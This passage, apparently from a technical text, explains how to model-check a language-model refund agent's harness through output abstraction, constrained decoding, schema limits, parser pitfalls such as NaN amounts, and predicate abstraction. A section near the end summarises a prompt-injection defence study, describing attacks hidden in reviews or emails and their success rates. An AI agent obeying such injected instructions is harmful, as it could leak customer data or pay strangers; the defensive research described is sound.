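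Models of similar size can also differ in how readily they call tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) mixed tasks that required a tool with control tasks that called for a direct answer. Llama-3.1-70B called tools almost regardless of whether the task required one, and its accuracy on the control tasks was 89 percentage points lower than Qwen2.5-72B's. If a developer swapped one for the other, the mix of `answer` and tool symbols would change greatly, but the arbitrary model already allows for this.

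These rates don't determine whether a symbol belongs in the alphabet, because a model that made no syntactic errors in 47 tasks may still make one over a million customer conversations. The verifier can drop a class only if outputs of that class are impossible, for example because the provider enforces a schema during generation.

The remaining errors are in content. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the main difficulty has moved from syntax to meaning, and reports a redundant-call rate of 23.06% for one Gemini model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, lists seven common errors from an earlier benchmark. A harness with a schema can catch four of them: invented tool names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting. The other three, wrong argument values, repeated calls and too few calls, produce only ordinary symbols. The review also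 cites a finding that models tend to make up a missing value when they should ask for it. For example, if a customer does not say how much to refund, the language model may pick a plausible amount, and the harness receives a valid `refund_small`.

### How fine should the classes be?

Two outputs may share a symbol only if they lead to the same next states from every abstract state and carry the same labels for the property being checked. In the refund agent, an unknown tool name and a reply with two calls meet both conditions, since both trigger the same retry code and neither causes a payment.

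By this criterion, the rule on large refunds needs only six symbols instead of eight, because `lookup` and `email` both leave the state unchanged, and `answer` and `refusal` both end the run. The two extra symbols become useful when the shop adds rules, for instance that no email goes out before an order lookup, or that every refused case reaches an employee.

Merging `answer`, `refusal` and `malformed` into one symbol, `no_call`, would make the alphabet too coarse for the refund harness, which ends the run after an answer but retries after a malformed output. If the verifier lets `no_call` end the run, the finite model will omit the retry code and therefore the repeated payment. The merged symbol would suit one of Anthropic's sample loops, which runs tools on `tool_use` and returns anything else as the final response.

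The verifier could keep `no_call` and give it both steps, one that ends the run and one that retries. This would be sound, as with the earlier refund of 150 that might or might not go through. The checker would reach the same states as before, because the arbitrary model could already choose either output. But an engineer who read `no_call` in a counterexample would not know which kind of reply to reproduce, and no one could write a formula about refusals.

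At the other extreme, the verifier could give each whole amount from 1 to 10,000 its own symbol. The refund agent waits for the language model in six of its 20 states, so with eight symbols the checker has 48 combinations of state and symbol to consider. With 10,006 symbols it has 60,036 combinations, but it finds no new states or violations because the harness only compares the amount with 100. The larger alphabet also has no symbol for a refund of 40.50.

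### Mappers in protocol learning

Engineers who study network protocols had the same problem before language models existed. In automata learning, a program called a learner sends messages to a system without access to its code, records the responses and builds a state machine that would produce the same responses. Real messages carry names, addresses and sequence numbers, so the number of possible messages is unlimited. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager report in *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata* that the best learners of the time could handle at most about 10,000 states.

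*Generating Models of Infinite-State Communication Protocols using Regular Inference with Abstraction* (Aarts, Jonsson and Uijen, 2010) puts a translator, which later work calls a mapper, between the learner and the system. The mapper turns each abstract symbol the learner chooses into a valid message, with a suitable sequence number for instance, and turns the system's response back into a symbol. A person who knows how the protocol handles its data has to supply the mapper. The team used this method to learn a model of a simulator's implementation of SIP, a protocol that sets up internet phone calls. The model has 29 states, 3,741 transitions and 17 variables, and would be far too large for any learner if it were written out without variables.

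A mapper may have a memory, in the form of its own state machine. A function Υ(r, a) then gives the symbol for a concrete action a when the mapper is in state r. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager's example is a website that emails a temporary password to a user who has forgotten theirs. Which string counts as "temporary password" depends on what the site sent earlier.

The refund agent's α has no memory, which some rules would require. Suppose the shop forbids two refunds on the same order. A language model that calls `issue_refund` twice for one order would break this rule, but α gives both calls the same symbol. A mapper could store the set of refunded orders and return `refund_repeat` for an order in the set and `refund_new` for any other. The finite model would then show whether the harness rejects `refund_repeat`, and it wouldn't need to contain any order numbers.

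The 2010 theory was stricter than verifying an agent requires. Its main theorem applies only if, in each state of the mapper, a symbol determines the system's concrete output, so that the learned model loses no information. `refund_large` would fail this condition because it covers refunds of both 101 and 5,000. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager later extended the theory to "forgetful" mappers, which lose information and over-approximate the system, as α does.

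### An orchestrator with a handful of outcomes

A development team described a much coarser alphabet in *Specifying a multimodal AI orchestrator in TLA+ before implementation*, a post on the mailing list for TLA+, the specification language that the checker TLC reads. The team's system coordinates separate AI services for image analysis, text, image and video generation, and search. The team worried that a timeout or malformed response could start a chain of retries and leave a user paying for a video that never arrived.

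The specification let each AI service return any value from a fixed set of outcomes, such as Success or Timeout, without modeling the service's internal logic, and described what the orchestrator did next. TLC explored about 58,000 states for the backend and 30,000 for the user interface, and it exposed several serious logic flaws before anyone had written the code. The team reports no logic failures in the first three months of use. When a secondary search service went down in one incident, the orchestrator bypassed it and delivered the main result. The trial was short and had no unverified version for comparison, so the flaws that TLC found at the design stage are better evidence for the method.

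Outcomes like these are enough for rules about billing and retries, which depend on whether a service delivered a reply and not on the reply's content. The refund rule would need finer classes, because a successful reply might request either a lookup or a payment of 5,000.

Timeout also differs in kind from the refund agent's eight symbols, because a call that times out returns no string for α to classify. Anthropic similarly distinguishes stop reasons, which come with a reply, from failed requests, which come with an HTTP error code. Automata learning has a special symbol, δ, for a system that produces no output. The refund agent's verifier can add a similar symbol, or let `malformed` cover timeouts if the harness handles both with the same retry code and the same count.

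## How far can a schema make the model's output finite?

A schema is a machine-readable description of the structured outputs a developer allows. An engine enforces it while the language model generates its reply, which makes some classes of output impossible. Depending on its field types, a schema can cut the possible outputs to a few dozen or leave far more than any model checker could list.

### A schema for the refund tool

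Most providers use JSON Schema, a language for describing data in the JSON text format. A definition of `issue_refund` in OpenAI's layout could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 10000}
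    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `properties` entry names the two arguments and gives each a type. The `pattern` limits order numbers to eight digits, and `minimum` and `maximum` bound the amount. `required` makes both arguments compulsory, and the last line forbids any others. Of the other three tools, `lookup_order` takes the same order number, `send_email` takes an address and a body, and `ask_human` takes a question. The body and the question are plain strings of any length.

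### Constrained decoding

A schema in the prompt is only a request. Constrained decoding enforces it by blocking, at each generation step, every token that would break the schema. The engine first compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, in which each state permits certain tokens. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formulation to Willard and Louf, whose work led to the software library Outlines. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give the procedure that then runs once per token:

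1. The engine updates the automaton's state from the text so far.
2. It computes a mask, which marks the tokens that this state permits.
3. The language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
4. The engine sets the probability of every unmarked token to zero and samples from the rest.
5. If the sampled token is the end marker, generation stops.

If the language model assigns token t the probability p(t), and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, then each permitted token t ends up with probability p(t)/Z. Z must be above zero, so at least one permitted token must have nonzero probability.

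Suppose a field called `decision` must be `"refund"`, `"reject"` or `"ask"`, and the language model has only seven tokens: a quotation mark, `re`, `fund`, `ject`, `ask`, `Sure` and the end marker.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Permitted | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `Sure` 0.7, `"` 0.3 | `"` | `"` 1 |
| `"` | `re` 0.5, `ask` 0.3, `Sure` 0.2 | `re`, `ask` | `re` 0.625, `ask` 0.375 |
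| `"re` | `ject` 0.6, `fund` 0.2, `ask` 0.2 | `ject`, `fund` | `ject` 0.75, `fund` 0.25 |
| `"refund`, `"reject` or `"ask` | `"` 1 | `"` | `"` 1 |
| the closed string | end marker 1 | end marker | end marker 1 |

Without the mask, the reply would begin with "Sure" 70% of the time. The mask limits the result to `reject` (probability 0.47), `ask` (0.375) or `refund` (0.16).

The mask also changes the relative probabilities of valid answers. The unconstrained model writes `"reject"` and `"ask"` equally often, with probability 0.09 each, but the constrained model writes `"reject"` more often. After `"re`, the engine blocks an invalid token that has probability 0.2 and shares that probability between `ject` and `fund`. In the unconstrained model, that token would have led to an invalid answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that aim to keep the original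 proportions, and notes that doing so exactly is intractable. The verifier can ignore the change, because the arbitrary model allows all three values whatever their probabilities.

### Counting what a schema admits

Suppose the shop adds a triage step, in which a language model reads the customer's email and returns a decision from the list of three, a reason from a list of five, and a yes-or-no flag for urgent cases. The schema admits 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 outputs, and the verifier could give each its own symbol. (These are 30 parsed objects. JSON lets a writer add spaces or spell a letter as a numeric code, so each object may correspond to many strings.)

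Enums (fixed lists of values) and booleans keep the number of possible outputs small, but optional fields raise it quickly. Twenty-four optional booleans, each true, false or absent, give 3²⁴ combinations, about 282 billion.

A bounded integer also has finitely many values, but often too many to list. If the shop stores refunds as whole cents from 1 to 1,000,000 and there are 10⁸ possible order numbers, `issue_refund` has 10¹⁴ valid calls. A checker that tried a million calls per second would need more than three years to try them all from a single state. The verifier has to group the amounts, as the refund alphabet does with its two refund symbols. The schema above also allows infinitely many amounts between 0.01 and 10,000, because `number` accepts decimals of any length. OpenAI's `multipleOf` keyword can limit them to steps of 0.01.

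Free strings allow far more values. A string of exactly 200 ASCII characters has 128²⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10⁴²¹, which is finite but too many for any checker to visit one by one. The decoder's automaton still needs only about 200 states for this field because it just counts characters. A field of unlimited length needs even fewer, since one state can loop back to itself, so a finite automaton can enforce a schema that admits infinitely many outputs.

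The number of possible values for an array depends on its maximum length. A list of up to three triage results, each with 30 possible values, has 1 + 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,931 values, and a list without a maximum length has infinitely many. For an agent, a list can also put several actions in one call. If `issue_refund` took an array of refunds, one symbol would represent a batch of refunds, and the verifier would have to model the loop that issues them.

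A recursive schema refers to itself. For example, an order search might accept a filter that is either "paid", "shipped" or two smaller filters joined by "and". There are 2 possible filters with no nesting, 6 with up to one level, 38 with up to two, 1,446 with up to three, and more than 2 million with up to four. If the schema sets no limit on depth, a finite-state automaton cannot check that every bracket has a partner, because it has a fixed number of states and the number of open brackets has no limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the engine XGrammar handles such cases with a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack. Again, the engine can enforce the format, but the verifier does not get a finite list of outputs.

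### What providers guarantee

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* promises that setting `strict: true` on a tool makes the arguments follow the schema and the tool name always valid. OpenAI makes a similar promise for its structured outputs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the company's older JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON, so a reply in that mode may still lack a required field such as an amount.

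Both companies support only part of JSON Schema, and their subsets differ in ways that affect the count:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| `minimum`, `maximum`, `multipleOf` | supported | not supported |
| Array length | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Recursive schemas | supported | not supported |
| Optional fields | none, but a field may be null | up to 24 per request |
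| `pattern` | supported | simple patterns only |

With OpenAI, a developer can set the `maximum` keyword to 100 to prevent the language model from requesting a refund above 100, although OpenAI's fine-tuned models don't support this keyword. With Anthropic, the same schema causes an error. Anthropic's client libraries can transform an unsupported schema into one that its service accepts, so the verifier should count outputs from the schema the library sends, not the one in the source code. Anthropic also limits size, allowing up to 20 strict tools per request and stopping schema compilation after 180 seconds.

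The guarantee has exceptions even for supported schemas. Refusals and truncated replies may still break the schema, and OpenAI's content filter can halt generation partway. How often replies are truncated depends on the token limit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems and found that a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of replies, while a limit of 1,024 cut off 0.2%. With the model's reasoning text switched on, the reasoning used up all 256 tokens and no reply contained an answer.

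Capitalisation is a less obvious exception. Anthropic does not guarantee it for enum values, so a schema that lists "needs approval" may produce "needs Approval", with no error and an ordinary stop reason. If the triage step used that value, and the harness held the case only when the text was exactly "needs approval" and paid otherwise, it would pay a case it should have held. Anthropic recommends ignoring capitalisation when comparing enum values. The verifier should also check what the harness does with a value that matches nothing on its list.

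For the refund agent, strict mode on all four tools removes no symbols unless the developer also caps the amount. The language model can still call any tool, answer in prose, or refuse. `malformed` no longer covers unknown tool names and bad arguments, but it still covers truncated replies and replies with two calls. A verifier who drops a symbol because a schema rules it out also has to trust the provider's engine to enforce that schema. The developer can avoid this by validating every reply again in the harness and treating failures as `malformed`, so that the restriction holds even if the engine has a fault.

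### How well engines enforce schemas

Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on 9,558 real schemas. They call a schema "declared covered" if the system accepts it without an error, and "empirically covered" if the outputs in the experiment also satisfied it. Verification requires true coverage, in which the system permits exactly the valid outputs, but no finite number of test runs can establish this.

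For function calls, the open-source engines produced valid output for 93% to 96% of schemas, compared with 90% for the language model alone. In the hardest group tested, with 100 to 500 fields per schema, the best engine, Guidance, produced valid output for 41% of schemas, and Outlines for 3%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of that group, but every output it produced was valid. OpenAI and Google evidently chose to reject schemas they could not enforce reliably.

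The same experiment used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of feature, to find out how the open-source engines fail. The figures are the number of categories in which each failure occurred at least once:

| Failure | Outlines | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to compile the schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Blocks a valid output | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
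| Permits an invalid output | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

These failures have different consequences for a safety check. If a schema does not compile, the developer notices. An engine that blocks valid outputs may make the agent less useful, but the finite model still covers everything the agent can do. An engine that permits invalid outputs breaks the proof, because the real agent can produce an output that has no symbol. In early 2025, XGrammar compiled nearly every schema but often enforced less than the schema required, so a verifier who relied on the engine alone could have an invalid proof with no compile error to reveal it.

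Newer results are better, although they cover easier or fewer schemas. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema without constraints, and all of them did with either Outlines or XGrammar. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average. In *STAGE* (2026), which tests how well text is converted into JSON, XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 schemas. It rejected the other 53 because they used the keywords `format`, `multipleOf` or `uniqueItems`, which is better than silently ignoring those keywords.

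### Does the constraint make answers worse?

Developers may avoid strict schemas if they expect them to make the agent less capable, and researchers disagree about how large the effect is.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) proves that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. This is because the constrained probability of the correct answer is its original probability divided by the Z values along its path, none of which is above 1. If `reject` is the right decision in the seven-token example, masking raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.47. In the paper's tests on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding with the same prompt and format. Geng and colleagues had also found small gains, for instance from 80.1% to 83.8% on school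 mathematics with Guidance.

The proof doesn't cover a schema that leaves the model no room to reason. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics fell to 10% when the researchers forced it to reply with a function call, because it wrote the function's arguments without any working. Plain JSON mode caused no statistically significant drop.

Lee and colleagues measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately. Across six open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of four commercial models, the three newer ones lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when a grammar forced it to write XML. Verma's chapter *The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request* reaches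 the opposite conclusion about open models, attributing the loss to enforcement. In *STAGE*, switching on the grammar improved the structure of Qwen3-4B's outputs but lowered the share of correct values from 69.1% to 66.9%.

The disagreement probably has more to do with set-up than with masking itself, since masking has a different effect after the model has finished reasoning than while it is still working out the answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely and format the result afterwards. Anthropic's service already does this when thinking is enabled, because its grammar doesn't apply to the thinking text. The refund agent's tool calls are short, so a strict schema poses little risk to accuracy if the developer leaves room for reasoning before each call.

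### Valid calls that do harm

A request to refund 5,000 satisfies the schema for `issue_refund` whether or not an employee has approved it. The schema describes a single reply and can't check the approval flag, so the harness still has to enforce the refund rule. `format: email` accepts every well-formed address, including an attacker's. The developer could limit addresses with an enum, or remove the field and have the harness look up the customer's address in the order.

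Tool calls that satisfy a schema can still be wrong. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that constrained decoding raised the share of Llama-3.1-70B's tool calls with valid arguments from 51.94% to 100%, but the model's accuracy on the function-calling tasks reached only 86.41%. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model also reached 100% validity, but its accuracy was 32.84%. In an example from Chavan, a task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model only ever requested the search, which the schema allowed because it required at least one call. Another model requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

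A strict schema can make a model give a false answer when none of the allowed answers fits. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to fill in the fields. If a customer writes to complain about the weather, the triage model still has to output one of three decisions and one of five reasons. Adding a sixth reason, "unclear", would let it output an accurate reason, and would raise the number of possible outputs from 30 to 36.

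### When the parser accepts more than the schema

The harness acts on what its parser returns, and a parser may accept strings that the schema forbids. The choice of parser can also change results substantially. When Verma used three different programs to extract final answers from the same model outputs, the measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

The JSON standard has no way to write infinity or "not a number", but Python's `json` module accepts `NaN` and `Infinity` by default, according to its documentation. Suppose the language model returns `NaN` as the refund amount, and the harness asks for approval if `amount > 100`. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so the harness skips the approval check and sends the request to the payment service. A validator that rejects amounts below the minimum or above the maximum would let NaN through for the same reason. If the harness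 then adds the amount to a daily total, the total becomes NaN, and the test for whether it exceeds the daily limit will never succeed again.

A correct constrained-decoding engine never produces `NaN`, because `NaN` isn't valid JSON. But the harness may also receive output from a tool without strict mode, a backup model at another provider, or an engine that enforces only part of the schema. An alphabet derived from the schema alone has no symbol for a `NaN` from any of these sources, which breaks the condition that the deployed parser agrees with α.

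The developer can use the `parse_constant` option to make the parser raise an error, which puts the reply into `malformed`. This option doesn't catch `1e999`, a valid JSON number that Python converts to infinity because it is too large to store. A more robust fix is to reverse the test so that the harness pays without approval only if the amount is at least 0.01 and at most 100. NaN and infinity fail that test, as do negative amounts, which Anthropic's supported keywords cannot exclude from a number field.

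### Restricting a model that reads untrusted text

In some designs the schema does produce a small alphabet, which the developer uses to defend against prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a product review or an email. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot choose actions. It can send only integers, decimal numbers, booleans and values from a fixed list to a privileged model, which chooses the actions without seeing the text. The provider's structured-output feature enforces this restriction.

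A single integer cannot encode a sentence such as "send me the customer's calendar", but a long list of integers could, so Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of arrays.

They built three agents with and without the defence. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and from 0 to 10 on how relevant it is, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible outputs per review. The calendar agent receives a list of proposed meeting times from a fixed set of slots. The bug-fixing agent receives a bug category, a difficulty estimate, and a list of file and line numbers.

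| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The experiments used one fixed attack text per agent, so the absence of successful attacks would by itself be weak evidence that the agents could resist a more inventive attacker. The design is a stronger argument, because no text from the attacker reaches the model that acts. How much usefulness an agent loses depends on how much of the useful information fits into the permitted types. Two scores summarise a review well enough to help someone choose a product, but a bug report contains explanations that a category and some line numbers can't convey.

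The defence removes instructions but doesn't filter out false claims. A seller can still write a glowing false review, and the quarantined model may pass along a score of 10. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their threat model.

The triage step could work the same way for the refund agent. If ordinary code acted on its 30 possible results, the verifier could list them all, add `refusal` and `malformed`, and check the code against 32 symbols. If a second language model acted on them, as in the agents that Jacob and colleagues built, the arbitrary model would still let that second model request any tool after any result, so the defence wouldn't change the outcome of checking the refund rule. The defence would still benefit the shop, because the refund rule doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the agent send a customer's details to a stranger or pay 90 to somebody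 who is owed nothing.

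## How does predicate abstraction sort free-form arguments into cases?

The refund alphabet covers every valid call to `issue_refund` with two symbols, `refund_small` and `refund_large`, and a verifier can find that split by reading the code. With more rules and arguments, a method helps. The usual one is predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saidi introduced in 1997 in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*.

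### From predicates to classes

A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on a call's arguments and the program's state, such as "the amount is above 100" or "the approval flag is yes". Given k predicates p₁, …, pₖ, each combination of a state s and a call w gets a list of k truth values:

α(s, w) = (p₁(s, w), …, pₖ(s, w))

Two combinations belong to the same class if their lists match. There are at most 2ᵏ lists, and so at most 2ᵏ classes, however many amounts the schema allows.

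With the predicates "amount above 100", "amount above 500" and "approved", unapproved requests for 501 and 5,000 both get the list (yes, yes, no), so they fall into the same class. Three predicates give eight possible lists, but two of them would require an amount above 500 and not above 100, so only six classes have members.

A constraint solver can find the empty classes automatically. Given a set of conditions, it returns values that satisfy all of them, proves that no such values exist, or gives up.

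### How a solver finds the abstract steps

Existential abstraction adds a step from class a to class b if the harness can take it in even one case, and a solver can search for that case. Let g be the guard, the condition under which the harness takes the step, and let b′ be the conditions of class b applied to the values after the step. The step belongs in the finite model exactly when the solver can satisfy

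a ∧ g ∧ b′

With ten predicates, one step could lead to any of 1,024 classes, so the solver may have to answer 1,024 such questions for each starting class. Graf and Saïdi used a cheaper rule that treats each predicate p separately. Their tool tries to prove two statements:

- a ∧ g → p′, which means that p always holds after the step
- a ∧ g → ¬p′, which means that p never holds after the step

If the tool proves one of them, that determines the new value of p. If it proves neither, it allows both values. Ten predicates then need at most 20 proof attempts, plus one to check whether the guard can hold. A proof may fail because the statement is false or because the prover is too weak, but a failure may add extra steps to the finite model and does not remove any real ones.

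Suppose the harness pays an approved refund of more than 100 and then resets the approval flag. The tool proves that the predicate "approved" is always false after this step. It can't prove that "amount above 100" is always true or always false, because the next amount comes from the language model's next reply and can be anything. The finite model therefore allows both values, so the arbitrary model can choose either `refund_small` or `refund_large`.

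Ball, Podelski and Rajamani defined the faster rule exactly in *Boolean and Cartesian Abstraction for Model Checking C Programs*. They call it Cartesian abstraction and write 1, 0 or \* for true, false and unknown. It loses precision because it does not track how predicates depend on each other. In their example, adapted here to refunds, a program copies `amount` into a variable `quoted`, and the predicates are "quoted above 100", "quoted below 100" and "amount equals 100". At the start, `quoted` is 100 and `amount` is not, so after the copy `quoted` must be either above or below 100. The Cartesian rule marks both of those predicates as unknown, which also allows neither to hold, leaving `quoted` at exactly 100. If the harness had a fault that appeared only at 100, the checker would report it here, although this step cannot cause it. Adding a fourth predicate, "amount above 100", removes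 the false case.

Ball and colleagues worked on SLAM, a Microsoft project that checked Windows device drivers. They recovered most of the lost precision by tracking combinations of truth values separately, and described the remaining loss as negligible in practice. They used the tools to check a serial-port driver of a few thousand lines.

### Where the predicates come from

The guards in the harness are the obvious source of predicates, and Graf and Saïdi regard them as essential. If the finite model tracks every guard, the arguments in a class either all pass a given guard or all fail it. Graf and Saïdi also split compound conditions into parts, so the refund guard "the amount is at most 100, or the flag is yes" gives two predicates.

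Other predicates come from the property, since the verifier cannot state the refund rule without "amount above 100". Tool preconditions also suggest predicates. If the payment service rejects a refund that exceeds the order's price, "amount above the order's price" is a candidate. Without it, the finite model must allow such a refund to either succeed or fail, which is sound but less precise.

Taking predicates independently from the code and the written rule is safest, because the two may differ. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool with a written limit of "$500 or less", but the policy meant to enforce it permits a call only if `context.input.amount < 500`. Using both conditions as predicates gives three classes: below 500, exactly 500, and above 500. The rule and the policy differ only at exactly 500, where the policy is stricter. This mistake only makes the shop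 refuse a refund it meant to allow, but the opposite mistake would let through a payment that the rule forbids. AWS also applies automated reasoning to draft policies to find ones that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

Predicates taken from the guards and the property are sometimes not enough. Graf and Saïdi checked a protocol that resends lost messages, and wanted to prove that the list of received messages always matched the list of sent ones, except perhaps for the latest. Using the predicates in the guards, they generated a model with five abstract states in 68 seconds, but the proof failed. Adding the predicates in the property did not help. The proof succeeded after they added a predicate about the protocol's internal state, namely that the last message in the channel was the latest one sent.

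Finding such a predicate takes some insight, and a language model can supply it without putting the proof at risk. Any set of predicates gives an over-approximation, so a useless suggestion costs time and may leave some false alarms, but it cannot make an unsafe harness pass. The language model has more influence if it also supplies the facts. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), an agent translates program code into logical statements, and the system asks it up to five times for any that are missing. If the statements are still insufficient, the verification step returns "inconclusive", which is a safe outcome. A false statement about the code would be more dangerous than a missing one. (Engineers can also learn predicates from logs, which raises problems of its own.)

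### Text arguments

Solvers can reason about text as well as numbers, within limits. Order numbers in the refund schema match the regular expression `^[0-9]{8}$`, meaning exactly eight digits. Suppose the harness treats an order number that begins with 9 as a business order. A solver can turn both conditions into finite automata, combine them, and find a string that satisfies both, such as 90000000. If it combines the eight-digit condition with "begins with EU", no string satisfies both, and the verifier can drop that class.

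Predicates about length reduce to arithmetic. If the harness accepts email bodies of up to 500 characters and appends a 100-character footer, the total length can't exceed 600 characters, and the solver can prove this without using the text of any email.

These questions are worth putting to a solver because text guards are easy to get wrong. One of AWS's sample policies permits a transfer if the user's list of permissions matches `*payment:process*`, where each asterisk stands for any text. The asterisks allow for other permissions in the list, but they also let `payment:process_history` match, which might only permit viewing old payments. A solver can find such a string by searching for one that passes the guard without containing `payment:process` as a separate word. In the refund agent, a test that an email address ends with `shop.example` has the same weakness, because it accepts `someone@notshop.example`.

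Conversions between text and numbers are harder. Suppose the harness receives the amount as text and compares it with "100" alphabetically. The text "0500" comes before "100", so the harness treats it as small, while the payment service reads it as 500. To find this fault, the solver must relate the characters to the number they represent. This is possible for short strings, but no algorithm can decide every combination of string equations, lengths and conversions for strings of unlimited length. Finite automata also cannot handle some features of practical regular expressions, such as requiring later text to repeat earlier text.

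If the solver gives up or runs out of time, the verifier keeps the step, so the abstraction stays sound. Ball and colleagues point out that no theorem prover can compute the exact abstraction for every program, so their method also has to work with incomplete answers. The developer can often make the solver's question easier by limiting the length of a field, but the harness has to enforce that limit. If the verifier limits only the strings that the solver considers, the result doesn't cover longer ones.

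### Splitting the refund symbol

Verifiers rarely start with the right predicates. In 2000, Clarke and colleagues automated the search with a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Build a finite model from the current classes.
2. Run the model checker. If the property holds, stop, because it also holds for the real program.
3. If the checker returns a counterexample, test whether the real program can follow it. If it can, report the fault and stop.
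4. Otherwise, split a class so that this counterexample disappears, and go back to step 1.

For the test in step 3, their program starts with all initial concrete states in the counterexample's first class and computes which states in the second class they can reach, then which states in the third class those can reach, and so on. If at any point it finds no reachable states in the next class, the counterexample is spurious.

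Clarke and colleagues illustrate the split with a variable whose values, 1 to 12, are grouped into four classes of three consecutive values. The counterexample passes through all four classes. But the only value the program can reach in the third class is 9, which has no step into the fourth. The abstract step exists because 7, also in the third class, has such a step, but the program never reaches 7. The refinement has to separate 7 from 9, and can put 8 with either. When there are many values like 8, finding the split with the fewest new classes is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Clarke and colleagues put all such values on the same side as 7, which worked well in their experiments.

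Now suppose the verifier of the refund agent starts with a single symbol, `refund`, for every valid refund call. The harness can pay a refund of 40 without approval, so the finite model has a step that pays on `refund` with the flag at no. Some refunds are above 100, so this step may also carry the label `paid_large`. The checker reports a violation after one call. To test it, the solver looks for an amount that satisfies three conditions:

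- The flag is no.
- The amount is above 100.
- The guard passes: the amount is at most 100, or the flag is yes.

No amount does, so the counterexample is spurious. The finite model already tracks the flag, but not whether the amount is above 100. Adding that predicate splits `refund` into `refund_small` and `refund_large`, and the solver works out again when the harness can pay:

| Symbol | Flag at no | Flag at yes |
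|---|---|---|
| `refund_small` | can pay | can pay |
| `refund_large` | cannot pay | can pay |

No unapproved step is now labeled `paid_large`, so the checker proves that the rule holds. Clarke and colleagues' program would have avoided the first round because it takes its initial predicates from the conditions in the code and the property.

The solver has to use the same arithmetic as the harness. A solver that works with ordinary numbers would treat "pay if the amount is at most 100" and "pay unless the amount is above 100" as the same guard and miss the `NaN` payment that only the second allows.

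### A cap on each order's total

The shop now notices that a customer could receive several small refunds on one order, and adds a rule: the total refunded on an order without approval must not exceed 100. The verifier picks one arbitrary order and tracks its unapproved total, which starts at 0:

**G** (total ≤ 100)

The harness hasn't changed, except that it now rejects amounts below 0.01. The new property adds the predicate "total above 100".

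The checker's first counterexample is a single `refund_small` that takes the total from "at most 100" to "above 100". The solver finds it spurious, because the total starts at 0 and one small refund can't raise it above 100. The class "at most 100" was too broad because it contained both 0 and 60. Adding the predicate "total equals 0" separates them.

The next counterexample contains two small refunds. The solver looks for two amounts, each between 0.01 and 100, that add up to more than 100, and it can return 60 and 60. The harness would pay both, so the customer would receive 120 without anyone's approval. This counterexample counts as real because nothing in the harness code stops the payments if the language model requests them.

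The developer repairs the harness by storing the unapproved total for each order:

```python
if approved or total + amount <= 100:
    pay(order_id, amount)
    if not approved:
        total = total + amount
    approved = False
```

The code is now correct, but the checker reports the same two refunds again. It treats the test and the addition as separate steps, and between them it keeps only the information in its current predicates. Those predicates establish that the total and the amount are each at most 100, which doesn't rule out a sum of 120. The solver then checks the whole path. The test requires total + amount ≤ 100 while the violation requires total + amount > 100, so the counterexample is spurious.

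The missing predicate is "total plus amount above 100", which relates the language model's argument to a value that the harness has stored. If it is false before the addition, the new total is at most 100. With this predicate, the finite model remembers the result of the test, and the checker proves the cap. (A verifier who modelled the test and the addition as one step would not need it, because the solver would consider the guard and the new total together. But real harnesses often call a payment service in between.)

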